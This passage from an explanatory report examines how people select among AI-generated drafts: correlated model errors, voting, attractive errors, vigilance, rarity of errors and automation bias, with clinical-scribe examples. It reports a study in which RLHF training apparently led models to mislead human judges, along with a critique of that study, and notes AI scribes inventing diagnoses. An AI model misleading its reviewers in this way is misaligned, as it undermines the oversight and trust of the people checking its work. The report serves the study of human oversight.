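Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, with step-by-step reasoning on and then off, keeping everything else the same. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar errors were across different models by counting how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong option.

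| Source of the two wrong answers | Type of question | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, reasoning on | Graduate science, four options | 74–77% | 33% | Althoubi |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | Graduate science, four options | 61–65% | 33% | Althoubi |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | Competition maths, open answer | 19–26% | near 0% | Althoubi |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | Competition maths, open answer | 10–14% | near 0% | Althoubi |
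| Two of 71 models | General knowledge, four options | 60% | 33% | Kim and colleagues |
| Two of 349 models | General knowledge, mostly ten options | 42% | 13% | Kim and colleagues |

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but more accurate models also share more errors, whoever made them. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection.

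The two studies suggest that better models are likely to give reviewers fewer sets of candidates with errors in them, but that the candidates in those sets are more likely to agree on the error. Reasoning made Qwen3's wrong answers more alike but also rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of its answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

When most candidates make the same mistake, a majority vote selects it. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of one Gemini model scored 77.4%, below the 80.2% of the best single run. The runs tended to repeat the same misreading, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem across 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the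 time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a lawyer who knew the answer would nearly always have found it in the set.

Candidates sometimes make different errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points to school-level maths problems, on which majority voting raised one model's accuracy by 17.9 points in an early test because different attempts went wrong at different steps. Slips in a long calculation probably also differ between attempts, while misunderstandings of the question are more likely to be shared, as with the circle that passes through three points. An AI scribe might mishear a dose in one draft and not the next if it transcribes the recording afresh each time. But if it writes all three drafts from one transcript that lacks the word "penicillin", none of them can contain it.

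### What agreement between drafts is worth

Shared errors weaken the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose each draft gets a particular fact wrong 20% of the time. If two drafts err independently, both are wrong 4% of the time. If two wrong versions match a tenth of the time, the drafts agree on the same wrong version 0.4% of the time and on the right one 64% of the time. A fact they agree on is therefore wrong only 0.6% of the time, so agreement is nearly as good as checking the fact.

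Now suppose the errors are correlated (0.5), so that both drafts are wrong 12% of the time, and that their wrong versions match in three out of four of those cases. The drafts then agree on the same wrong version 9% of the time and on the right one 72% of the time, so a fact on which they agree is now wrong 11% of the time. That is better than the 20% error rate of a single draft, but few clinicians would stop checking doses if one in nine were wrong.

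With the same figures, a reviewer who checked only the differences between the drafts could find 98% of a draft's errors in the independent case, but only 55% in the correlated case. The other 45% are in both drafts, so they look like points on which the AI system is confident, and a reviewer who is short of time will probably skip them. The inputs are invented, and the table above can't supply real ones, because its studies measured short answers with one correct version. In the experiment with seven commercial scribes, four added a diagnosis that the clinician had not given, which suggests that clinical summaries can contain shared errors too.

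*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent attempts a set of N correlated ones is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is ever worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. The natural remedy is to tell the model to approach the problem differently each time, for example by working backwards or by trying small cases first. That did not help in the competition maths problems the work describes.

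*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for effective sample size, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. A reviewer therefore learns much less when drafts from three companies' models agree than when drafts from three colleagues do.

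### Choosing when no candidate is right

Police line-ups show what people do when the right option is missing. In a test Gary Wells reported in 1993, some witnesses to a staged crime saw a line-up that contained the culprit, and others saw the same line-up with the culprit removed and not replaced. More than half of the first group picked the culprit. The share who picked nobody was only about ten percentage points higher in the second group. It should have been more than fifty points higher if witnesses had compared each face with their memory and picked only a match. Most of the choices that would have gone to the culprit went to other faces instead, above all to the one that was the second most popular choice in the first group.

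Psychologists still dispute why, but removing the right answer from a set leads many people to pick the next best option when they should pick nothing.

The comparison between a lineup without the culprit and a set of AI drafts holds best when each draft has a different error, such as three different wrong doses. The clinician remembers a dose that none of the drafts matches, and the nearest one may look good enough. The comparison holds less well when every draft omits the same fact, such as an allergy. A clinician who has forgotten the allergy is even less likely to notice the omission than a witness is to notice that the culprit is missing, because the witness knows what to look for.

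In other ways the clinician is better placed than the witness. A witness has only a fading memory of a face, which each look at the line-up may alter, while the clinician can go back to the recording or the patient's chart as often as they like. A wrong draft is also partly right, so a person can repair it, which isn't possible with a wrong face. And a clinician who picks the best of three incomplete drafts has done what the task asked, whereas a witness who picks the wrong face has failed.

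Xu and colleagues' experiment includes a small test of this with AI answers, because on some questions both of the model's suggestions were wrong. On 18 of those questions, most participants who saw the suggestions still gave the right answer, in many cases by correcting a suggestion that was nearly right. On another 15, most people answered correctly without help, but most of those who saw the suggestions did not. Participants could write their own answers. If they had been limited to choosing one of the two suggestions, they would have got all 33 questions wrong.

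## Errors that make an output look better

A reviewer can also let through an error that appears in only one candidate, if the error makes that candidate look best. Suppose the patient whose ramipril dose went up also mentions headaches "now and then", and the clinician doesn't settle on a cause. The clinician also advises the patient to pause the tablets during any illness with vomiting or diarrhoea. A cautious draft of the summary records "occasional headaches, cause unclear" and includes the advice. A confident draft records "tension headaches twice a week", adds "chest clear" although nobody listened to the patient's chest, and leaves out the advice.

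The confident draft has four errors, and each could help it get chosen. "Twice a week" is falsely precise, "tension" expresses certainty the clinician didn't have, and the chest examination is an invented detail that makes the visit look thorough. Leaving out the advice makes the plan shorter and smoother to read. A clinician who compares the drafts for clarity and detail may well pick the confident one.

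### When choosing by appearance does worse than chance

The earlier formula assumed that a reviewer who notices no error picks at random. Suppose instead that the reviewer picks the better-looking candidate. When exactly one of two candidates is faulty and the reviewer has missed the error, let w be the probability that they pick the faulty one. If the error doesn't affect appearance, w is 0.5, and if it makes the candidate look better, w is higher. With p again the chance that a candidate contains the error and d the detection rate,

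share of faulty picks = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − d)w.

Suppose each candidate independently has a 20% chance of being faulty (p = 0.2), and when only one of a pair is faulty, the reviewer has a 25% chance of noticing the error (d = 0.25). If they miss it, they go by appearance and pick the faulty candidate 80% of the time (w = 0.8). In 100 pairs, on average, both candidates are faulty in 4 and exactly one is faulty in 32. The reviewer notices the error in 8 of those 32 pairs and picks the sound candidate. In the other 24, they pick the faulty candidate about 19 times. With the 4 pairs where both are faulty, about 23 picks are faulty, compared with 20 if the reviewer picked at random.

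| Detection rate d | Error doesn't affect appearance (w = 0.5) | Error usually wins if missed (w = 0.8) | Error always wins if missed (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 29.6% | 36.0% |
| 25% | 16.0% | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| 75% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 12.0% |

A reviewer's choice is worse than a random pick whenever (1 − d)w is above one half. At w = 0.8, that happens if the reviewer notices fewer than 37.5% of the errors. For errors like these, judged quality can be negatively correlated with true quality, in which case an output that looks better is more likely to be wrong.

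A reviewer who notices at least half of these errors can't do worse than chance with two candidates, but can with more. If the detection rate d is 50% and the reviewer always picks a candidate with a missed error when there is one, the share of faulty picks rises from 20% with two candidates to 34% with four and 57% with eight. It rises because each extra candidate is another chance for an attractive error to appear. In the earlier model, extra candidates never did harm as long as the detection rate stayed the same.

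The calculation covers one kind of error at a time. The same reviewer may reject every garbled draft and most drafts with a wrong dose, so selection can raise average quality even if more drafts with invented examinations get through.

### Early evidence

Researchers began measuring this in 2023, with models much weaker than today's. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of AI outputs and another mark which of ten kinds of error each contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less. The raters may have missed these errors or may not have minded them, so an output containing one could still score well.

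In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously or assertively. They checked a sample of the answers themselves and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. The crowdworkers thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers counted fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A person who relied on the crowdworkers' impression to pick the more accurate answer would tend to pick the wrong one.

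Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. That figure alone doesn't show a bias, because good answers may sound more assured.

These raters scored each output separately. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) instead asked people to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. They had GPT-4 write correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, at about 100 or 50 words, and edited them where the flaws hadn't come out as intended. One flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 people the researchers call experts, who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries.

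Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rate chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the share of points each side should expect in a direct contest, with a tie worth half a point. In the table, a figure above 50% means the judges would do worse than a coin toss at choosing the factually correct answer.

| Answer with about three factual errors | Correct answer | Flawed answer's expected share: crowdworkers | Flawed answer's expected share: graduates |
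|---|---|---|---|
| Long, major errors | Long | 41% | 17% |
| Long, major errors | Long, with bad grammar | 51% | 22% |
| Long, major errors | Short | 58% | 31% |
| Long, minor errors | Short | 59% | 49% |

When the answers were the same length and had good grammar, both the crowdworkers and the graduates preferred the correct one, so the false statements were not attractive in themselves. Flawed answers had an advantage with the crowdworkers because they were longer. Selection still favors wrong content if it tends to come with something people like. The graduates were much better at resisting major errors, but they gave a shorter correct answer no advantage over a longer one with a few minor errors. Their ratings come from only 200 comparisons.

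If people approve outputs for the wrong reasons, training a model on their approval could make its errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that people approved wrong answers more often after such training. The share of mistaken judgements rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions about a text and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks.

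Later work casts doubt on the size of that effect, and the original figures are weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original experiment's code and report serious faults. The training software had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model that scored its answers wasn't given the story, so the model could improve its score only by sounding convincing. When they fixed these faults in one of the question-answering set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, and they still consider the danger plausible.

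### What later studies found

People can pick the more accurate of two answers more often than chance when the faulty one has no particular advantage in appearance. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each prompt, then added errors to one of them by hand. Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. They declared a tie 18% of the time and, when they chose an answer, picked the unaltered one 76.8% of the time.

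That is a success rate of 72%, counting ties as half. If a reviewer notices the error with probability d and otherwise guesses, they succeed with probability (1 + d)/2, so 72% corresponds to a detection rate of about 44%. This is one of the few direct tests of human selection with planted errors, and it suggests that the appeal of the faulty answer matters a great deal. At that detection rate, choosing between two candidates would do worse than chance only if reviewers who missed the error chose the faulty candidate more than about 89% of the time.

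Citations are a good test of whether errors can make an answer look better, because readers see them at once but have to open the source to check them. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported the claim beside them raised an answer's chance of winning, with a coefficient of 0.29 in a statistical model of the votes. Irrelevant citations raised it almost as much, with a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

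Other users seem more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations but more varied sources. They also rated answers lower when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. A reader can spot that mismatch without opening the cited works, so the lower ratings are weaker evidence that anyone checked what those works contain.

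The effect of length also varies. *SciArena* reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 on three other sites where users vote on AI outputs. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Casual voting may make such effects larger. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both responses before voting.

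A preference for longer text isn't always a mistake. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs generated at several levels of quality. Always picking the longer output would have been right in 99.3% of comparisons, but people picked the better one only 66.9% of the time. A follow-up made the weaker output the longer one, but the researchers caution that this still can't isolate a bias toward length, because the extra text may contain useful analysis.

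The largest set of choices by professionals comes from *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 26,804 choices between AI answers to clinical questions. More than 700 clinicians made the choices without knowing which model had written which answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 for harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for the third most preferred and 6.8% for the second least preferred. However, the models didn't all answer the same cases, so these differences may partly reflect how hard the cases were.

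Elhassan and colleagues also analyzed choices within pairs, which avoids much of that problem. Length, clarity and completeness predicted each choice slightly better than the clinicians' own scores for accuracy and harmlessness did. Completeness isn't purely "surface-level", as the researchers describe these features, because an answer that omits an urgent warning is both less complete and less safe. The result therefore shows that safety didn't dominate the choice, but not that clinicians were choosing by style.

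The study found little evidence that clinicians penalise caution. Whether an answer refused the question or told the patient to seek further care hardly helped to predict which answer won, though the researchers detected both with simple text rules that may have missed subtler caveats. Hosking's crowdworkers, by contrast, gave cautious answers the lowest ratings, so leaving out a caveat may help a draft more with lay readers than with clinicians.

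### Choices whose quality shows only later

The clinician can settle the headache question today by asking the patient. Some choices can't be checked this way because their results are months away, so the reviewer has little to judge by besides appearance.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert scores for research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. 43 researchers each carried out one idea for a study of language models, spending 103 hours on average. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had written the other 24. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects on the same ten-point scales that other experts had used for the written ideas. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew which ideas came from the model.

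| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but not afterwards. Stricter reviewing in the second round can't easily explain this, because the human ideas went through the same two rounds and their scores fell much less. The experiment therefore shows that the early scores greatly overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. It doesn't show that the human ideas were better, because their final lead isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once.

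Some of the appeal came from impractical plans. One AI idea proposed recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers. A reviewer of the written idea praised this as a possible major contribution, but the researcher who carried it out had to use an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Excluding those six didn't change the main result, so these replacements weren't the main cause. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had.

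The experiment compared AI ideas with human ones and didn't ask anyone to choose among AI candidates. But scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. With only 24 AI ideas, this could easily be due to chance. If the correlation is real, picking the most exciting AI proposal would tend to produce a worse project than picking at random.

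Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied a task closer to human selection. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals by Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, showing them three proposals for the same question at a time. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussing the proposals in pairs, researchers agreed with people outside their pair 68% of the time, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. Misreading a proposal caused 17% of the disagreements that came up in discussion. Others arose because the researchers expected different results from an experiment or cared about different things.

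For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points out of five above the other. Excluding ties, other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. This figure measures agreement on pairs chosen for being clear, though Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of expert accuracy. Anthropic explains in its summary that agreement is the main measure because it is unclear what the true answers are.

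Agreement can be higher or lower than accuracy. If each of two experts independently picks the better proposal with probability r, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 53% would then mean that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. But the experts may share a weakness, such as favoring ambitious plans. They could then agree 77% of the time and be right much less often, just as two AI drafts can give the same wrong dose. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to carry out the proposals and compare the results.

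### What a stated reason proves

An organisation that can't check a choice directly might ask the reviewer to write a reason for it. Wu's swap experiment, in which annotators missed 91% of 200 swaps, also shows what such reasons contain. AI raters compared each reason with both responses without knowing whether the annotator had noticed the swap, and a person then checked the raters' classifications.

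| What the annotator wrote after a swap | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave a reason too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In about one swap in five, annotators defended the response they had rejected. One annotator had chosen a response explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because the name is linked to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected response, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet. The annotator praised it for "specific and accurate information" about Lucifer's brightness. A detailed reason can therefore be as unreliable as a vague one, since this annotator took a confidently stated detail as a sign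 of accuracy.

People may also leave out what influenced them when they explain a choice. Wu recounts an older experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Similarly, a reviewer who picks a draft for its length or confident tone could sincerely write that it was the most accurate.

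None of this shows that the annotators' original choices were wrong, and a third of the reasons still fitted those choices. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but those labels record other people's preferences, not which response was correct. The responses were also short and didn't matter to the annotators personally. A clinician would probably be quicker to object to a swapped summary of their own patient's visit.

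A record of what the reviewer read might be better evidence than a reason written afterwards. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes storing eye-tracking data alongside each preference. In one example, an annotator comparing two suggestions for flavouring beef patties lingered on an odd claim that people use mayonnaise as a weapon, and chose the response that contained it. The eye-tracking data show that the annotator read the claim, but not whether they believed it, checked it or decided it didn't matter.

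## Fatigue, rare errors and reliance on the generator

A clinician who sees 25 patients a day and picks one of four draft summaries for each visit reads 100 drafts a day. Suppose the clinician catches a wrong dose at nine in the morning and misses a similar one at five. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, but wrong doses may also be so rare that the clinician no longer expects them, or the clinician may have come to trust the AI scribe after months of good drafts.

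Two of these causes would affect even a well-rested reviewer, though people often call all of them fatigue. The causes predict different patterns of missed errors.

| Cause | When the reviewer misses more | Effect of a break | Effect of a better generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Late in a long session | Detection recovers | None |
| Rarity of errors | All day, if few drafts contain errors | None | Detection falls |
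| Trust in the source | All day, especially on points the reviewer can't check | None | Detection falls as the reviewer's trust grows |

Only time on task is a direct reason not to offer more candidates. With four drafts per visit, the clinician reaches the 100th draft at the 25th patient instead of the 100th. Extra drafts don't make errors rarer, because the share of drafts that contain an error stays the same. They could strengthen trust if they agree, since nearly everyone in Lee and colleagues' experiment followed AI passages that all gave the same answer.

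### Time on task

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a laboratory test published in 1948. Observers watched a pointer that moved one step every second, like the hand of a clock, and had to report when it jumped two steps, which it did about 24 times an hour. *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959) states that observers on a two-hour watch reported 84% of the double steps in the first half-hour, then 74%, 73% and 72% in the next three. Psychologists call this kind of decline the vigilance decrement.

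Mackworth drew his explanation from research on conditioning. Nobody told the observers whether they had been right, so he thought their response to the signal faded, as a trained animal's does when the rewards stop. Experiments by Holland, which Ahr also describes, suggest that people look less often as a session goes on. Holland's participants sat in the dark and had to press a key to light a dial for 0.07 seconds. When signals came at irregular intervals, participants pressed the key less often late in the session. If something similar happens with documents, a tired reviewer misses errors partly by skipping lines.

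Later explanations mostly attribute the decrement to overload or underload, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Either constant attention drains people's mental resources, or the work is so dull that their minds wander. Choosing among four drafts demands more than watching a pointer, so it could worsen overload while relieving boredom.

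In laboratory tasks, vigilance declines most when events come quickly and when people must compare each event with a standard held in memory. A reviewer with two drafts side by side can compare the doses on the screen, which might be less tiring than checking one draft from memory.

### Breast screening as a test in real work

In English breast screening, two experts read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) in batches of about 35 women. If attention fades during a batch, experts who read in the same order are least alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether reversing the second expert's order would help one catch what the other missed.

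Their randomised trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Readers working in opposite orders found cancer in 0.88% of women, and readers working in the same order found it in 0.87%, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Reversing the order should also have made the two readers disagree more often, but it didn't.

The trial tested ordinary practice, so the researchers did not control working conditions or record breaks. In the reversed group, 13% of readings did not follow the plan. At 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the other 16.

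The researchers also tested whether individual readers found fewer cancers as a batch went on. In laboratory studies, the decline in detection is usually complete within 25 to 35 minutes, and reading 40 women's mammograms takes 20 to 30 minutes. The odds of finding a cancer fell by an estimated 1% between the first woman and the 40th, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 5% higher. That interval makes it unlikely that detection fell as much as it did among Mackworth's observers, whose detection rate dropped by 12% in relative terms between the first half-hour and the second.

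In their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed the same readers through longer sessions of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. They again found no statistically significant fall in cancer detection. The odds ratio was 0.998 for every five women read (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, or 40 such steps, this compounds to 0.998⁴⁰ = 0.92, which means about 8% lower odds of detection, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher. A collapse in detection is therefore implausible, but a modest decline in very long sessions remains possible.

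False alarms fell as readers went from calling back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman. Their average reading time dropped from 74 seconds to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers became less willing to call women back, but no worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. At the start, readers were calling back women with very slight signs, so they missed few additional cancers when they called back fewer women.

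That may not hold everywhere. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, cancer detection fell by a relative 5% over the first 100 cases in a reading session, and false alarms fell by 19%. The researchers had no data on missed cancers and could not rule out that readers had put difficult cases aside for later.

If reviewers of AI drafts also become more lenient during a session, clinicians who can refuse every draft will refuse fewer later in the session, including fewer bad ones. Leniency should matter less when clinicians only pick the better of two drafts, because it favors both equally.

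### Why reading drafts may differ from watching a pointer

Mackworth's pointer gave each signal only once, so an observer whose mind wandered for a second could not go back to it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such brief laboratory signals with screening images, which stay in view until the expert moves on. Screening experts also choose when to rest and know that a missed cancer will harm someone, whereas laboratory volunteers know they are in an experiment.

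Control over the pace seems to matter. In one test, airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and take breaks when they liked detected as many planted threats as those who worked for only 20 minutes. Detection declined over time only when bags arrived quickly.

Reviewing drafts is much like reading mammograms, because the text stays on the screen and the reader decides when to move on. But a clinician with another patient waiting is under time pressure, like a baggage screener whose bags arrive quickly.

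Reading faster may also make reviewers miss more errors in text than in mammograms. Experts can tell within about a quarter of a second whether a mammogram contains something abnormal, which may be why screening readers in England could speed up by a quarter without missing noticeably more cancers. Nobody can tell at a glance that a dose should be 5 mg instead of 10 mg. Screening readers in England must also read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, while many people who review AI output have no training in it. The screening results are therefore a good reason not to assume that reviewers of AI output get worse through the day, but weak evidence that they don't.

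### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this result and says that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

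Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The images were identical, so harder cases can't explain the difference, but the radiologists in the later session also knew they were being tested.

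Haste explains some of the misses. People who keep answering "nothing there" start giving that answer too quickly out of habit. In one laboratory experiment, participants who could take back their last answer caught many of their own mistakes. Selection might weaken this habit because the answer varies from case to case. The best draft may be A for one patient and C for the next. But a reviewer could still get into the habit of reading only far enough to form a preference.

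*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people detect rare targets. Forcing slower responses did not raise detection, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that did was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but it also raised false alarms.

The rarity of each kind of error also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Unfamiliarity may explain some of that gap, since players had seldom seen the rarest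 items. Similarly, a reviewer of drafts who catches wrong doses every week may miss the one summary in a thousand that belongs to another patient.

### Error density in proofreading

These experiments used images, but Ahr tested the same idea with text by asking 216 students to proofread a 15-page chapter on the geography of Canada. Six groups of 36 read versions with different numbers of typing errors. The results for the first ten pages were as follows:

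| Errors per five pages | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| 6 | 71% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 15 | 78% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 60 | 85% |
| 120 | 79% |

Detection rose with the number of errors up to about six per page and then fell somewhat. False alarms followed no clear pattern, so the students who found more errors weren't simply marking more words.

For the last five pages, Ahr changed the number of errors, so that some students went from many errors to few and others from few to many. Students who had seen many errors earlier showed no statistically significant advantage on these pages, and the current number of errors made no significant difference either. Students found 75% of errors at the lowest density, 74% at the middle one and 80% at the highest. The experiment therefore gives modest support for a prevalence effect in proofreading. Even its cleanest text had more than one error per page, far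 more than a good AI draft should contain.

An older experiment that Ahr describes is closer to checking a dose. Participants checked whether dials were set correctly. They caught 81% of the wrong settings when 1.7% of all settings were wrong, and 95% when 21% were wrong.

If 2% of drafts contain an error and errors are independent, a set of four drafts for one patient has a 7.8% chance (1 − 0.98⁴) of containing at least one. Reviewers will therefore expect an error in one of every 50 drafts or for about one in every 13 patients, depending on which they count. The experiments on images and proofreading don't show which expectation would determine how carefully people read.

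### Why a better generator still lets fewer errors through

When a generator makes fewer errors, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them simply because errors are rare. This effect is separate from the possibility, raised earlier, that a better system's remaining errors are harder to see. Even so, the total number of errors usually falls as the generator improves.

In Wolfe's figures, people miss 7% of targets when prevalence is 50% and 30% when it is 1%. The miss rate is about four times as high at the lower prevalence, but there are fewer than a tenth as many misses. In 10,000 images, people would miss 350 of 5,000 targets at 50% prevalence and 30 of 100 at 1%.

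People selecting among candidates also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a clinician chooses between two independent drafts from an AI scribe for each of 1,000 visits, picking at random when both look clean. A better scribe makes a tenth as many errors, and this rarity lowers the clinician's detection rate from 75% to 50%.

| Per 1,000 visits | Older scribe | Better scribe |
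|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts with an error | 20% | 2% |
| Clinician's detection rate | 75% | 50% |
| Faulty summaries if the clinician picked at random | 200 | 20 |
| Faulty summaries after the clinician's choice | 80 | 10 |
| Faulty summaries that choosing prevented | 120 | 10 |
| Drafts read for each faulty summary prevented | 17 | about 200 |

If detection had stayed at 75%, about 5 faulty summaries would have got through with the better scribe instead of 10. The drop in detection doubles the number of faulty summaries that get through, but patients are still much safer than with the older scribe. Even a clinician who noticed nothing would let through only 20.

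The clinician's effort does become less valuable, since reading 2,000 drafts used to prevent 120 faulty summaries and now prevents 10. A hospital could reasonably decide that the time is better spent elsewhere, unless the remaining errors are the ones most likely to hurt somebody. The example also counts every error equally. If a scribe stopped making harmless errors but made dangerous ones as often as before, errors would be rarer overall, and the clinician would catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

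### Two other meanings of omission and commission

Researchers who study trust in automation use "omission" and "commission" for people's mistakes, not for faults in a draft. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. They defined an error of omission as failing to respond to an event because the computer didn't announce it, and an error of commission as following a wrong recommendation, even when training and other instruments contradict it.

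The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people who used it made both kinds of error. On the monitoring task, people without it did better. The instruments that contradicted its bad recommendations were always correct and available, so lack of information doesn't explain why people followed them.

Suppose an AI scribe highlights low-confidence lines in its draft but doesn't highlight a line that gives a dose as "10 mg" instead of 5 mg. A clinician who passes over the wrong dose because it isn't highlighted makes what Skitka and colleagues call an omission error, although the draft itself contains a commission error. If the clinician sees 5 mg in the prescription record and changes the record to match the draft, that is a commission error in their sense. Both are over-reliance, because the clinician accepts the wrong dose because it came from the scribe.

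### When rejecting an answer takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some wrong. Each worker judged one figure for each of ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong.

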